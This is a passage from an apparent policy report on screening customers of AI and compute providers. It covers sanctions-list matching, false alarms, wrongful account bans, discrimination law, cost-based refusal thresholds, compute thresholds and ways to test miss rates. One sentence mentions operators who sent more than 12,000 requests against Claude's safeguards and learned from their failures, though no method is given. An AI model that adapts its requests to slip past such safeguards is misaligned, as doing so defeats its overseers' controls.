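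A reviewer's overall accuracy won't reveal the problem. Someone who cleared all 10,094 alerts without reading them would be right 99% of the time.

People also tend to overlook things they rarely find. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images, a task similar to screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. True alerts are about as rare at the invented provider. Comparing two customer records is slower and more deliberate, so the 30% miss rate may not apply.

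Many compliance staff get even less practice. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises banks and other financial firms, has examined sanctions controls at more than 150 firms since February 2022. According to the FCA's *Sanctions systems and controls in our firms* (2026), 95% of the firms that used automated or repeat customer screening had found no true matches among their clients since 2022. Many probably had no sanctioned clients, but a firm whose reviewers wrongly dismissed every true alert would have reported the same result.

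Alert handling was a common cause of the suspected breaches that firms reported to the FCA. At one wholesale bank, analysts under pressure to meet internal targets skipped a mandatory escalation step and missed the connection between salary payments and a sanctioned shipowner. At a retail bank, the software raised correct alerts after a new sanctions listing, but the bank let transactions through before anyone restricted the account. About 44% of firms resolved name alerts within one working day on average, while over a quarter took three to five days and some could not say how long they took.

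The first bank's analysts hurried, but the second bank was too slow. A provider can address both problems by restricting the account immediately when the match is strong, then giving the reviewer enough time. The FCA found that some firms did not restrict accounts properly while they investigated.

The FCA also tested firms' software with names from the UK sanctions list. The right sanctioned party was identified in 90% of the alerts when the names matched exactly and in 75% when the spelling varied slightly. These percentages cover only the alerts, so they do not measure how many test names produced no alert or how well staff would have handled the alerts. But an alert that points to the wrong list entry can mislead even a careful reviewer. If the customer is listed person A and the software suggests listed person B, the birth dates will conflict and the reviewer will have a good reason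 to clear a restricted party.

Bad customer data can cause an automated rule to clear a listed person by mistake. The FCA found records with missing dates of birth and others with placeholder dates. The rule that removed most of Huyut's false alerts cleared customers whose birth date conflicted with the list. A rule like that would also clear a listed person whose recorded birthday was a placeholder such as 1 January 1900, so it should apply only to dates that the provider has checked.

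Airport security companies have long inserted images of weapons into the scans their staff inspect, because real weapons are rare. A provider could similarly add test customers with listed parties' details to the review queue. This would give reviewers practice and show the provider which kinds of true alert they dismiss.

### What anti-money-laundering reports achieve

When banks' reviewers suspect money laundering, they report it to the authorities. The available figures on these reports don't measure how often the reviewers are right.

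Europol, the European Union's police agency, found in *From Suspicion to Action* (2017) that authorities investigated only about 10% of suspicious transaction reports further, a share that had hardly changed since 2006. The other 90% were not necessarily false alarms, since investigators may have lacked time or a report may have described a real crime too small to pursue. A report that nobody follows up immediately can also become useful later. The Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025) summarises a review by Mirko Nazzari and Peter Reuter, which found that American reports frequently add details or corroborating evidence to existing investigations, but found no evidence that anti-money-laundering laws deter laundering.

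The best-known estimate of the whole anti-money-laundering system's effect is in Ronald Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020), quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021). Pol estimated that current policy helps authorities intercept about $3 billion of the $3 trillion that criminals generate each year, or 0.1%, and costs banks and other businesses more than $300 billion, a hundred times the amount recovered.

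Both the numerator and the denominator are uncertain. Pol warned that the data were poorly validated and that his findings could not be definitive. A later EU report, which Paulic covered in *EU law enforcement agencies still only succeed in recovering a tiny proportion*, estimated the yearly revenue of nine criminal markets at between €92 billion and €188 billion. Seized assets were therefore between 2.2% and 4.4% of the total. According to the report, even the higher revenue figure was too low, and the true share was below 2%. These figures may also differ from Pol's partly because they count seized assets, which a court can later return.

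Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (2025), in *No Country for Dirty Money?*, raised the more basic objection that estimates of intercepted money leave out the crimes that the rules deter and how much they raise the cost of laundering. The researchers compared countries undergoing an FATF assessment, which pushes governments to tighten their rules, with countries that were not. Detected money-laundering cases rose by 31% in the assessed countries, but drug trafficking, human trafficking and fraud did not measurably change over the next four years. They point out that crime data are noisy and four years may be too short, so the result does not prove that the rules have no effect. Judge and Kashyap (2024), in *Anti-Money Laundering*, called the system expensive and apparently far from effective, but acknowledged that its efficacy is hard to measure.

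None of these percentages measures the share of launderers that banks miss, because a bank could recognise every launderer among its customers and the authorities might still seize very little. AI providers have an advantage because they can withhold service without waiting for an investigator to act on a report. They should still avoid copying the banks' habit of counting reports. RUSI's *The Global Anti-Financial Crime System is Broken* asks whether banks and police should shift resources from low-value reports to sharing information in real time.

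### What false alarms do to people

TransUnion, the credit agency whose alert stopped Sergio Ramirez from buying a car, began selling sanctions alerts in 2002. If a car dealer or another business paid for the service, software compared the consumer's first and last names with those on OFAC's list and put a "potential match" warning on the credit report when both matched. It compared nothing else, according to the US Supreme Court's opinion in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021). The company had already lost a similar case, *Cortez v. Trans Union* (2010), after confusing Sandra Cortez with a listed Colombian woman 27 years younger, an error that comparing birth dates would have prevented.

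Ramirez's wife had to buy the car in her own name. When he asked TransUnion for his file the next day, the copy he received did not mention the warning. A separate letter told him about it but left out the legally required summary of his rights. He consulted a lawyer and cancelled a trip to Mexico before TransUnion eventually removed the warning.

He sued on behalf of 8,185 people with similar warnings who had received similar letters. A jury found TransUnion liable to all of them for failing to use reasonable procedures to ensure accuracy and for the defective mailings. It awarded each person $984.22 in statutory damages and $6,353.08 in punitive damages, more than $60 million in total. An appeals court reduced the total to about $40 million.

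The Supreme Court reversed that judgment by five votes to four, holding that only people who had suffered "concrete harm" could seek damages in federal court. TransUnion had sent the reports of 1,853 class members to potential creditors during the seven months the case covered, so they could sue over its procedures. The other 6,332 could not, because the warnings had stayed in TransUnion's files. Only Ramirez could sue over the mailings, because nobody had shown that other class members had even opened theirs. Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by three colleagues, objected that Congress had already decided such misconduct deserved redress, as SCOTUSblog reported.

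The ruling shows why lawsuits do little to deter false alarms, though it did not excuse TransUnion's matching method. More than three quarters of the people wrongly flagged could not claim damages. PayPal, by contrast, paid $7.7 million, mostly because of one customer it failed to block. A company that considers only its legal costs will worry much more about misses than about false alarms.

#### Slack's closed accounts

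In December 2018, Slack mistakenly blocked accounts based on location data, showing that a provider can harm people without matching any names. The Associated Press's *Slack: Some accounts mistakenly deactivated during update* (2018) reported complaints from Canada and Belgium, and said the company declined to reveal how many accounts it had wrongly closed. One user complained of getting no notice, and a PhD student in Canada with no teammates in Iran asked whether Slack was closing the accounts of people of Iranian ethnicity, 9to5Mac reported.

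Slack denied this. But people who visit relatives in Iran are much more likely to have an Iranian IP address in their connection history, so a location rule can still mostly affect one ethnic group.

Slack restored most of the accounts within two days and invited anyone it had missed to ask for a review. It also decided that in future it would block connections from embargoed countries instead of closing accounts, so that a traveller could use their account again after going home. This change helped more than a better appeal form could have, because it made many mistakes temporary.

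#### Bans by AI developers

Confirmed cases of AI developers banning someone over a mistaken identity are hard to find. OpenAI introduced organisation verification in 2025, and most complaints about its checks since then concern failed verification and are unconfirmed. The clearest wrongful exclusions in 2026 were Anthropic's suspension of two models for Americans in June and, apparently, its April ban on a company with more than 60 accounts. Neither involved a mistaken identity.

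Anthropic publishes figures on bans for all reasons. It banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and granted 42,000 of them, according to 新智元's *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026). The 10.5% success rate could mean that appeals are nearly useless, as the article concludes, or that most of the bans were correct.

The 42,000 successful appeals are about 0.4% of all bans. That is roughly the minimum share of bans that were wrongful, assuming Anthropic reversed them because they were mistakes and not to give people a second chance. If customers who did not appeal were wrongly banned as often as those who did, about 1.2 million bans were wrongful. This estimate is probably much too high, because someone running thousands of fake accounts has little reason to appeal for each one. The true number could be anywhere between 42,000 and 1.2 million, or higher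 if Anthropic wrongly rejected many appeals.

In October 2026, Russian Claude users reported two waves of bans. According to The Moscow Times' *Пользователи ИИ от Claude в России пожаловались на блокировку аккаунтов* (2026), the first began on 1 October and affected people in Russia, who received letters mentioning only suspicious signals of a rule violation. One user had been paying $200 a month for over a year. The letters were unhelpful, but the bans were not false alarms, because Anthropic does not serve Russia.

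The later complaints are more worrying. Users said Anthropic blocked them after they verified their identity with Russian documents, according to Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026). Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) reported that one of them was a paying subscriber in New Zealand, and that Anthropic had not confirmed nationality as the cause. Some people with Chinese passports described similar closures in November, while others kept their access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access*.

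Anthropic's published rules depend on where a customer is and who owns a company, not on citizenship. If the subscriber really lived in New Zealand and Anthropic banned him because of his passport, the ban was a false alarm under Anthropic's own terms. But Anthropic may have had other evidence, such as earlier connections from Russia. Outsiders can't tell, and the subscriber can't either if the notice gave no specific reason.

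### Dropping whole groups of customers

Banks sometimes avoid reviewing individuals by closing the accounts of a whole group, a practice called de-risking. In 2013 Barclays told many British money-transfer companies that it would close their accounts. One of them, Dahabshiil, carried much of the money that Somalis abroad sent to their families. A High Court judge ordered Barclays to keep Dahabshiil's account open until a trial, and the two later settled. Financial institutions also commonly cut ties with entire low-income countries, according to the Global Anticorruption Blog, which cites South Sudan's difficulty in obtaining international finance.

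Banks may refuse a group of customers without reviewing each case, even when they believe most of them are honest. If a customer brings in $50 of profit a year and a proper review costs $100, refusing the customer is cheaper than reviewing the case. The US Treasury's *De-Risking Strategy* (2023) identified profitability as the main reason for the practice. A model developer has the same incentive with a $20 subscription.

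The damage can be hard to see in the overall false alarm rate. Suppose 20 of the invented compute provider's 300 customers have founders who moved from China, and five of those 20 are restricted. Dropping all 20 removes a third of the provider's 15 restricted customers. It also refuses 15 of the 285 eligible ones, which adds only about five percentage points to the overall false alarm rate, but the rate within the group is 100% because every eligible customer in it is refused.

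### Nationality, ethnicity and names

Refusing people because of their names is even less accurate. Suppose 50,000 of the million accounts at the larger provider have Chinese surnames, and so do 60 of its 100 restricted parties. Flagging all 50,000 would produce more than 800 false alarms for each restricted party it caught and would miss the other 40.

It may also be illegal, although the law varies by country and by the reason for the refusal.

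| Law | Refusing someone because of ethnicity | Refusing someone because of nationality |
|---|---|---|
| US federal law on contracts (Section 1981) | Prohibited | National origin alone is not covered; courts have disagreed about citizenship |
| California's Unruh Act | Prohibited | Prohibited, with an exception for immigration checks that federal law requires |
| Britain's Equality Act 2010 | Prohibited | Prohibited unless an exception applies, for example where British law requires it |
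| EU Race Equality Directive | Prohibited | Not covered |

A provider that uses a substitute for ethnicity may still break these laws. In *CHEZ* (2015), an electricity company had put meters out of reach in a mainly Roma district, supposedly to prevent tampering. The EU's Court of Justice held that this could be ethnic discrimination, even though the shopkeeper who complained was not Roma. A rule based on surnames would be at least as easy to challenge.

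Export controls sometimes make nationality relevant. The June 2026 order to Anthropic covered foreign nationals, and under long-standing US rules, giving a foreign national certain controlled technology inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. But a legal duty in one situation doesn't justify checks beyond that duty. In 2023 General Motors paid $365,000 to settle US Justice Department claims that it had demanded unnecessary documents from some non-citizen workers as part of its export-compliance procedure. That case concerned employment, but a cloud provider could make the same mistake with customers.

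Technology companies have also read sanctions on a country as if they covered its people everywhere. The digital rights group EFF reported that GitHub, the code-hosting service, closed the account of a computer science professor at a Canadian university during a wave of action against Iranians' accounts. EFF noted that the sanctions can be interpreted broadly, so the companies' caution was understandable. GitHub later obtained a US licence to serve developers in Iran, so it had much less need to guess who was Iranian.

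The safest use of a passport is to confirm who the customer is. If a Russian passport raises doubts about where the customer lives, the provider can ask for a residence permit or a recent bill. It should ask for the same evidence from any other customer whose location data is equally doubtful.

### A procedure for correcting mistakes

Suppose a man called Khalid Mehmood opens an account with a cloud provider that screens customers against Pakistan's list of proscribed persons. The list contains two men of that name, and he is neither of them. A good procedure would work roughly as follows.

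1. The provider tells him the same day that it has limited his account and that he can contest this.
2. It explains that his name matches two entries on a public list.
3. It asks for the details that could distinguish him, in this case his father's name and national ID number, and accepts them through a secure form.
4. It gives him a date for a decision, perhaps three working days after he replies, and a second reviewer if he disagrees.
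5. Meanwhile, he keeps whatever access the law allows and the provider can safely offer.
6. After clearing him, the provider records that he is not either of the listed men, so that the next scan does not flag him again.

The deadline has to be one that reviewers can meet. If the hypothetical provider with a million accounts screened them all at once, ten reviewers handling 40 alerts a day each would need about 25 working days to review the 10,094 alerts. The provider could meet a three-day deadline only by spreading out the screening, hiring many more reviewers or automatically clearing customers whose verified details conflict with the list.

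How much service the provider should allow during a review depends on the restriction. A strong match with a Treasury listing justifies a full suspension, because Treasury can penalise even unknowing violations. If the only doubt is whether a customer meets the provider's own terms, the provider can leave ordinary access open and withhold the most capable models or a larger cluster. OpenAI, for example, lets people who fail verification keep their existing access. The provider should also consider how much the customer could lose, since a week without service can harm someone who has built a product on it far more than someone who uses it to draft emails.

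The record of a cleared match should apply only to Mehmood and those two entries. If the provider marked him as safe in general, it would ignore a later entry that did describe him. The provider should also repeat the review if an entry changes or he changes his details. Similarly, when airlines confuse a traveller with someone on a watchlist, the US Department of Homeland Security can give the traveller a redress number to include in future bookings, which helps to prevent the same confusion.

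#### How much to explain

Some providers give vague reasons for refusals because they worry about teaching restricted parties what to change. The worry is reasonable, since the operators who tested more than 12,000 requests against Claude's safeguards learned from their failures. But how much an explanation reveals depends on the reason for the flag.

| Reason for the flag | What the provider can explain | What it may need to withhold |
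|---|---|---|
| Match with a public list | The entry, and the details that would distinguish the customer | The match threshold |
| Ownership | The rule, and the shareholdings it counted | Confidential sources |
| Location | The country where it thinks the customer is | The network signals it used |
| Linked accounts | That it suspects a link to a banned account | The shared details that revealed the link |

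Mehmood learns almost nothing that would help him evade screening, because the list is public. A real restricted party would learn that he needs a different ID number, but he would still have to produce a convincing document. An operator who learns which payment cards linked his accounts can buy new ones. When a provider wrongly merges the accounts of strangers, it can ask each customer to verify their identity and describe their work without revealing the evidence that linked the accounts.

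The base rate also affects the tradeoff between giving vague and specific reasons for a refusal. Suppose that with vague reasons, 30% of wrongly flagged customers get the decision reversed and 2% of flagged restricted parties regain access, and that with specific reasons, the figures rise to 80% and 10%. (All four percentages are invented.) By giving specific reasons, the provider with a million accounts would restore about 5,000 more eligible customers and wrongly readmit about eight more restricted parties. The provider with 300 customers, whose alerts are mostly true, would expect to restore one or two more eligible customers and readmit about one more restricted party. For a large cluster, the harm from that readmission may outweigh the benefit of restoring one or two customers, so the smaller provider would do better to keep its reasons general and interview each customer it flags.

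In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation normally entitles people to contest a decision that significantly affects them if software alone made it, and to have a human reconsider it. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that a person can also demand an intelligible explanation of how such a decision used their data. If the company wants to protect trade secrets, it must submit the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests. A similar arrangement could help with the hardest appeals against AI providers, because a regulator could examine the evidence linking two accounts without showing it to the customer.

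## Setting error tolerances and showing that they are met

No screening process avoids both misses and false alarms, so a provider has to decide how many of each it will accept. Those limits depend on how much harm each kind of error does, which varies with the service the customer wants. The provider then needs evidence that its error rates are within the limits.

### When to refuse a doubtful customer

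Suppose a provider has finished its checks and thinks there is a probability *p* that a customer is restricted. Let *M* be the cost of a miss and *F* the cost of a wrongful refusal. Serving the customer has an expected cost of *pM*, and refusing has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*. Refusing is cheaper when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If wrongly refusing a customer costs $5,000 and serving a restricted party costs $5 million, the provider should refuse any customer with more than about a 0.1% chance of being restricted. That includes a customer who has a 99.8% chance of being eligible. Serving 1,000 such customers would let in about two restricted parties, at a cost of $10 million, while refusing all of them would cost about $5 million.

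A high share of false alerts therefore does not by itself justify ignoring alerts. At the invented provider with a million accounts, each flagged customer has only a 0.94% chance of being restricted, but that is more than nine times the cutoff at these costs.

The rule applies only to customers whose status is in doubt. If a provider knows that the law forbids it to serve someone, the costs don't matter.

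#### Adding human review

Most providers can also ask a person to investigate. Suppose a review costs *R*, and the reviewer wrongly clears a share *a* of restricted parties and wrongly refuses a share *b* of eligible customers. The expected cost of a review is then

*R* + *paM* + (1 − *p*)*bF*.

The provider should choose whichever of the three options costs least. At an assumed cost of $200 per review, the table compares a perfect reviewer with one who wrongly clears 10% of restricted parties and wrongly refuses 2% of eligible customers.

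| Probability that the customer is restricted | Best choice with a perfect reviewer | Best choice with the fallible reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.004% | Serve | Serve |
| 0.004% to 0.007% | Review | Serve |
| 0.007% to 0.93% | Review | Review |
| 0.93% to 96% | Review | Refuse |
| Above 96% | Refuse | Refuse |

Almost every doubtful case is worth investigating with a perfect reviewer, but the fallible reviewer is much less useful for risky customers. A customer with a 5% chance of being restricted still has about a 0.5% chance after this reviewer clears them, which is five times the cutoff for refusal.

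Halving the cost of a review would raise the threshold for refusing a customer without one only from 0.93% to 0.95%, while halving the share of restricted parties that the reviewer wrongly clears would raise it to about 1.8%. A provider with risky customers should therefore spend money on better reviewers before trying to make reviews cheaper. It can also reserve reviews for uncertain cases, much as Allen and Hatfield used their slower language models only for uncertain pairs of names.

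### Problems with the rule

Nobody has a good estimate of *M*. Many restricted parties would use a cluster for something harmless, but one might use it to develop weapons. With *F* still at $5,000, the cutoff is about 1% if a miss costs $500,000 and 0.001% if it costs $500 million. People with such different estimates of *M* will therefore disagree about which customers to refuse.

The rule can still expose the assumptions behind a cutoff. A provider that refuses customers only when they have at least a 10% chance of being restricted is treating a miss as just nine times as bad as a wrongful refusal. If the provider thinks a miss would be worse than that for a large cluster, its cutoff there is too high.

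*M* should also count only the harm that a refusal would prevent. If a rejected party has a 60% chance of getting the same compute elsewhere, refusing it prevents only 40% of the harm, and the cutoff rises from 0.1% to 0.25%. But if every provider reasons this way, each will use the others' weak screening to justify its own, so a regulator setting one standard for the industry should set *M* to the full harm.

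Another difficulty is that the public suffers most of the harm from a miss, while the rejected customer suffers most of the harm from a false alarm. The provider loses a sale and pays the reviewers. Adding up these harms and losses doesn't show who bears them, since 400 wrongful refusals give the same total whether they are spread across all customers or concentrated on people from one country. Error tolerances should therefore limit the false alarm rate within each large group as well as overall.

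Restricted parties also adapt to screening. Suppose a provider reviews only new companies because just one of its 200 long-established customers is restricted. If ten more restricted parties each buy an old company and apply through it, the restricted share of established customers rises from 0.5% to about 5%. The provider's estimate will stay at 0.5% until somebody discovers the fronts. Providers should give less weight to signs of honesty that are cheap to buy, such as a company's age, even if those signs have been reliable so far.

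### Tolerances for three kinds of access

The table applies the rule to a training-scale cluster, sensitive capabilities for vetted users (such as a model with fewer restrictions on cybersecurity work), and ordinary API use, in which customers' software sends requests to a model. The tolerances are illustrative, and the costs and numbers of applicants are invented. The tolerances apply after review, so a false alarm here means a wrongful refusal.

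| | Training-scale cluster | Sensitive capabilities | Ordinary API use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 300 | 20,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Restricted applicants | 15 | 100 | 100 |
| Cost of a wrongful refusal | $200,000 | $5,000 | $200 |
| Cost of a miss | $100 million | $5 million | $20,000 |
| Refuse if probability exceeds | 0.2% | 0.1% | 1% |
| **Highest miss rate allowed** | 2% | 5% | 20% |
| **Highest false alarm rate allowed** | 3% | 2% | 0.05% |
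| Expected misses | 0.3 | 5 | 20 |
| Expected wrongful refusals | about 9 | about 400 | about 500 |
| Customers reviewed | 300 | 4,000 | about 10,000 |
| Time per review | 40 hours | 2 hours | 15 minutes |
| Total review time | 12,000 hours | 8,000 hours | about 2,500 hours |

For the cluster, whether screening costs less than refusing everyone depends largely on how many applicants are restricted. At $100 an hour for reviewers, misses, wrongful refusals and reviews would cost about $33 million in total, compared with $57 million for refusing everyone. Refusing everyone would be cheaper if the miss rate were above about 3.6%. But if only three of the 300 applicants were restricted, the miss rate could reach almost 19% before refusing everyone became cheaper.

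No published evidence shows that reviewers can catch 98% of well-prepared front companies. A provider that doubts it can catch that many should reduce the harm from each one it misses, for example by starting customers with a small allocation.

For sensitive capabilities, the result depends mostly on the assumption that each restricted party applies once. Under that assumption, the expected total cost is about $28 million, well below the $99.5 million cost of refusing everyone. If each party applied five times and each attempt independently had a 5% chance of success, about 23 would get in instead of five. The misses alone would cost about $113 million, and the provider would do better to close the programme. The 5% tolerance therefore has to apply to each party across all its attempts.

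The figure used here for the harm of a wrongful refusal could also be too low. A security researcher who is refused might otherwise have found a flaw in widely used software, and the public would then lose more than the researcher would.

For ordinary API use, serving everyone without screening would cost $2 million, while screening with review would cost about $750,000. Refusing all 10,094 flagged customers without review would cost about $2.1 million, more than not screening. These figures assume that a restricted party does only $20,000 of harm, which would be far too low for an operator with thousands of accounts, such as those Anthropic linked to Alibaba. A 20% miss rate is tolerable only if the provider also links accounts and limits how much a new customer can use.

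The limit of 500 wrongful refusals would also rule out requiring a passport and selfie from everyone, because even the best product in the US government's study of identity checks would wrongly refuse many times that number. The provider would still have to check names against sanctions lists, because Treasury can penalise it for missing a sanctioned customer even if the check costs more than it saves.

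### Compute thresholds

The idea of closely checking only the largest compute customers goes back to Egan and Heim's 2023 proposal. Microsoft had already called for KYC in AI, but Egan and Heim worked out how it could apply to compute providers. They wanted the US government to require KYC when a customer's project exceeded a set total number of calculations.

Egan and Heim suggested starting the threshold at roughly the amount of compute used to train GPT-4, a training run that had cost an estimated $50 million. Only a handful of models had reached that level, so the rule would have affected few customers, and the providers serving them were large enough to afford the work. Egan and Heim wanted to avoid the kind of expense that banks face, since compliance cost financial institutions an estimated $274 billion worldwide in 2022.

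Providers could have converted the chip-hours on a customer's bill into a number of calculations, without reading the customer's code or data. When a customer's total approached the threshold, the provider would start KYC. It would then verify the company and its beneficial owners, ask about the purpose of the project, and report customers who fitted a government "high-risk" profile.

Commerce's remote-access rule of November 2026 also has a compute threshold, but works differently.

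| | Egan and Heim's proposal | Commerce's rule |
|---|---|---|
| What the threshold measures | Total calculations over the whole project | Processing capacity provided to the customer |
| Level | About GPT-4's training run | 12,000,000 TPP, or about 760 Nvidia H200 chips |
| Whom it restricts above the threshold | Parties on the Entity List | Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country |
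| Running finished models | Left for later research | Covered |

Commerce's threshold catches much smaller customers. A cluster just at that threshold, running at 40% of its maximum 16-bit speed, would need about two years to do the roughly 2 × 10²⁵ calculations that GPT-4's training reportedly took. But a customer can stay slightly below a capacity limit indefinitely, whereas its total number of calculations would eventually cross Egan and Heim's threshold.

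The two policies also restrict different customers. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban on Chinese companies' access to cloud computing, partly because it could push those companies towards other suppliers. They wanted to use KYC to learn where the risks were before the government added controls. Commerce instead restricted companies with Chinese headquarters as a group.

The Biden administration's January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule would have limited how much computing power companies could buy. Companies from most countries could have applied to buy the equivalent of up to 320,000 advanced chips through 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The Commerce Department never enforced the rule, and its Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded it in November 2026.

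#### Objections to thresholds

Restricted parties can stay below a threshold if it is public. US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, and some customers split their deposits to avoid this, a practice called structuring. Egan and Heim expected some compute customers to divide large projects in the same way. Commerce's rule adds up a customer's compute across linked data centres, but a company could rent 500 H200s from each of four unrelated operators. Each operator would see about 7.9 million TPP, and none would see the total of 31.7 million. The operators could compare records, although Egan and Heim warned that US antitrust law might restrict this.

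Thresholds also become outdated. Egan and Heim expected the compute used for training to double every six to 12 months. At that rate, the largest projects would use eight to 64 times as much compute after three years, and many more customers would cross a fixed threshold. Developers also learn to achieve the same results with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. Egan and Heim therefore wanted government and industry to review the threshold regularly.

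Compute is also an imperfect measure of danger. Egan and Heim acknowledged that some specialised models raise concerns about biochemical weapons without needing much compute to train. A laboratory can also use distillation to obtain some of a stronger model's abilities through thousands of ordinary accounts, and a threshold for renting chips would not detect this.

These objections are more serious if customers below the threshold get no checks. A provider can use the threshold to decide who gets a 40-hour review, while still comparing smaller customers' names with the lists and watching for sudden growth.

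### Showing that the tolerances are met

A provider's normal records don't show which customers it wrongly cleared, so it has to estimate the miss rate by submitting test applications, auditing cleared customers and having a second team repeat some reviews.

#### Seeded test applications

In a seeded test, someone submits applications from invented restricted customers without telling the reviewers, and counts how many they miss. If the miss rate is *m*, the probability of no misses in *n* independent applications is (1 − *m*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *m* gives approximately 3/*n*. This is the 95% upper bound, the highest miss rate still reasonably consistent with a perfect score.

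| Miss rate to rule out | Tests needed if there are no misses | Tests needed if there is one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 22 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

It therefore takes about 300 tests to show that a miss rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%. A trial with 50 restricted parties can show only that the rate is probably below 6%, which is not enough to support an advertised rate of 0.1%.

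Requiring a perfect score can fail a good provider. A provider with a true miss rate of 1% has only a 22% chance of catching all 149 test applicants and so showing that its rate is below 2%. With 1,000 tests and up to 12 misses allowed, the same provider would pass about 79% of the time, and passing would be equally strong evidence that its rate is below 2%.

Tests take little time for ordinary API accounts but a lot for clusters. For clusters, 149 test applications at 40 hours each would take about 6,000 hours, half as much time as the provider spends on its real applicants. Reviewers might also notice the sudden increase in applications. Ten providers could share the work by running 15 tests each, but a perfect combined score would support a claim only about their average performance, and one poor provider could still miss many restricted parties.

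AML Analytics (2025), a company that sells tests of sanctions screening, describes how one regulator repeatedly tested the firms it supervised. The average score for exact names rose from 83.08% in the first round to 93.29% in the second, and for altered names from 69.92% to 89.19%. Testing probably helped firms find faults, but some may also have adjusted their software to suit the test.

#### Why seeded tests miss too little

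Seeded tests usually overstate how well a screen works, because restricted parties look for tricks that get past it, including ones the testers don't know about. Suppose 270 of 300 test applicants use altered names from a sanctions list and 30 apply through shell companies. If the provider catches all 300, the upper bound on its overall miss rate is 1%, but the bound for shell companies alone is about 10%. The 10% bound is the relevant one if most real restricted parties use shell companies.

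It is also hard to build a convincing front company for a test. A real one may have years of accounts, a director with a genuine passport and an office with staff. A tester usually has a few weeks and cannot legally submit forged documents. The test applications may also be too similar. If 300 of them use variant spellings of the same ten names, they provide much less evidence than 300 independent attempts.

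Many tests cover only the name-matching software. That software could flag every altered name, and the provider could still approve a restricted party because a reviewer dismissed the alert or nobody asked who would use the cluster. At least some tests should cover the whole process, from sign-up to the point where the provider would switch on the service.

#### Auditing cleared customers

An audit can find real fronts that no tester would have invented. Auditors take a sample of cleared customers, examine them much more thoroughly than the original reviewers did, and count how many are restricted.

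Random audits work poorly when restricted customers are rare. If the API provider meets its tolerance, it has 20 restricted parties among almost a million cleared accounts. A random audit of 3,000 accounts would find an average of 0.06 restricted parties, even if the auditors never made a mistake. The auditors would do better to examine accounts that scored just below the match threshold or suddenly increased their usage. To estimate the overall miss rate, they would then have to adjust for how they chose the sample.

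The cluster provider would have about 277 cleared customers. If it audited 100 at random and found no restricted party, up to six could still plausibly remain among the other 177. That would be 40% of the original 15, far above the 2% tolerance. With so few customers, it should audit them all.

When a government, journalist or competitor exposes a front company, a provider can also check its own screening by looking up whether that company ever applied and what the provider decided. If the provider had cleared eight of ten such companies after they became restricted, its true miss rate would be much higher than 2%, although the ten would not be a random sample.

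#### Independent re-review

A provider can also have a second team decide the same cases without seeing the first team's answers. Suppose the first team finds 40 restricted parties, the second finds 45, and 36 are on both lists. The first team found 36 of the second team's 45, or 80%. If the two teams' mistakes are independent, this suggests that the first team's 40 are about 80% of all the restricted parties, so there are about 50 and the first team missed about ten.

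Having a second team review screening decisions helps find careless ones, but it doesn't find fronts that deceive both teams. If both rely on the same false shareholder register, they will make the same mistake, and their agreement will make the miss rate appear lower than it is. The second team should therefore have access to other evidence, such as payment records or interviews with the customer's engineers.

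False alarms are easier to measure. The API provider has a record of every refusal, so an independent team can re-examine them all, including the 500 or so that were wrong. The provider still needs to count people who gave up during an identity check.

### The tolerances in legal standards

Laws on restricted parties rarely give an acceptable error rate, but the standard of liability has a similar effect.

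| Legal standard | Example | What happens after an honest miss |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | US Treasury sanctions | The provider can face a civil penalty even if it did not know |
| Knowledge | Commerce's remote-access rule | The licence requirement does not apply unless the provider knew, was aware of a high probability or deliberately avoided finding out |
| Reasonable diligence | The "reasonable belief" test in Commerce's 2024 proposal for cloud providers | The provider complies if its checks were good enough |

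Even under strict liability, a company may tolerate some misses, because it weighs the expected penalty against the profit. Suppose a miss on an ordinary account carries an expected penalty of $100,000 and the account earns $50. A provider considering only its own finances would refuse anyone with more than a 0.05% chance of being restricted, a cutoff 20 times stricter than the 1% in the earlier table. If a large cluster would earn it $3 million and the expected penalty for a miss were $1 million, the same provider would refuse only customers with more than a 75% chance of being restricted, compared with the table's cutoff of 0.2%. Strict liability can therefore make a company too strict with small customers and far too lenient with large ones, unless penalties grow with the value of the access.

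Enforcement matters as much as the wording of the law. Egan and Heim report that few banks complied with US reporting requirements between 1972 and 1985, when regulators did not enforce them. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985.

A knowledge standard can tolerate many more misses than the cost-based rule. US export regulations do not specify a percentage for "high probability", but if it means more than 50%, a provider could lawfully serve a customer with a 10% chance of being restricted. The cost-based rule would refuse a cluster to any customer whose chance is above 0.2%. A pure knowledge standard would also reward providers for asking fewer questions, so the clause about deliberate avoidance is essential.

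A diligence standard avoids punishing careful companies for front companies they could not have detected, but a provider may not know how much checking is enough. Commerce's suspended Affiliates Rule combines a duty to check with strict liability. WilmerHale's *Beware of Affiliates* explains that exporters have an "affirmative duty" to determine who owns the other parties to a transaction, and that they are often liable for violations even if they were not at fault. When several listed parties together own at least half of a customer, the exporter must identify even those with tiny stakes, because it must follow the most restrictive licensing terms that apply to any of them.

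None of these standards sets a limit on false alarms. A provider that wrongly refuses 10% of its applicants can comply fully with sanctions law, although anti-discrimination and data-protection laws give some customers a remedy.

#### Have regulators set a number?

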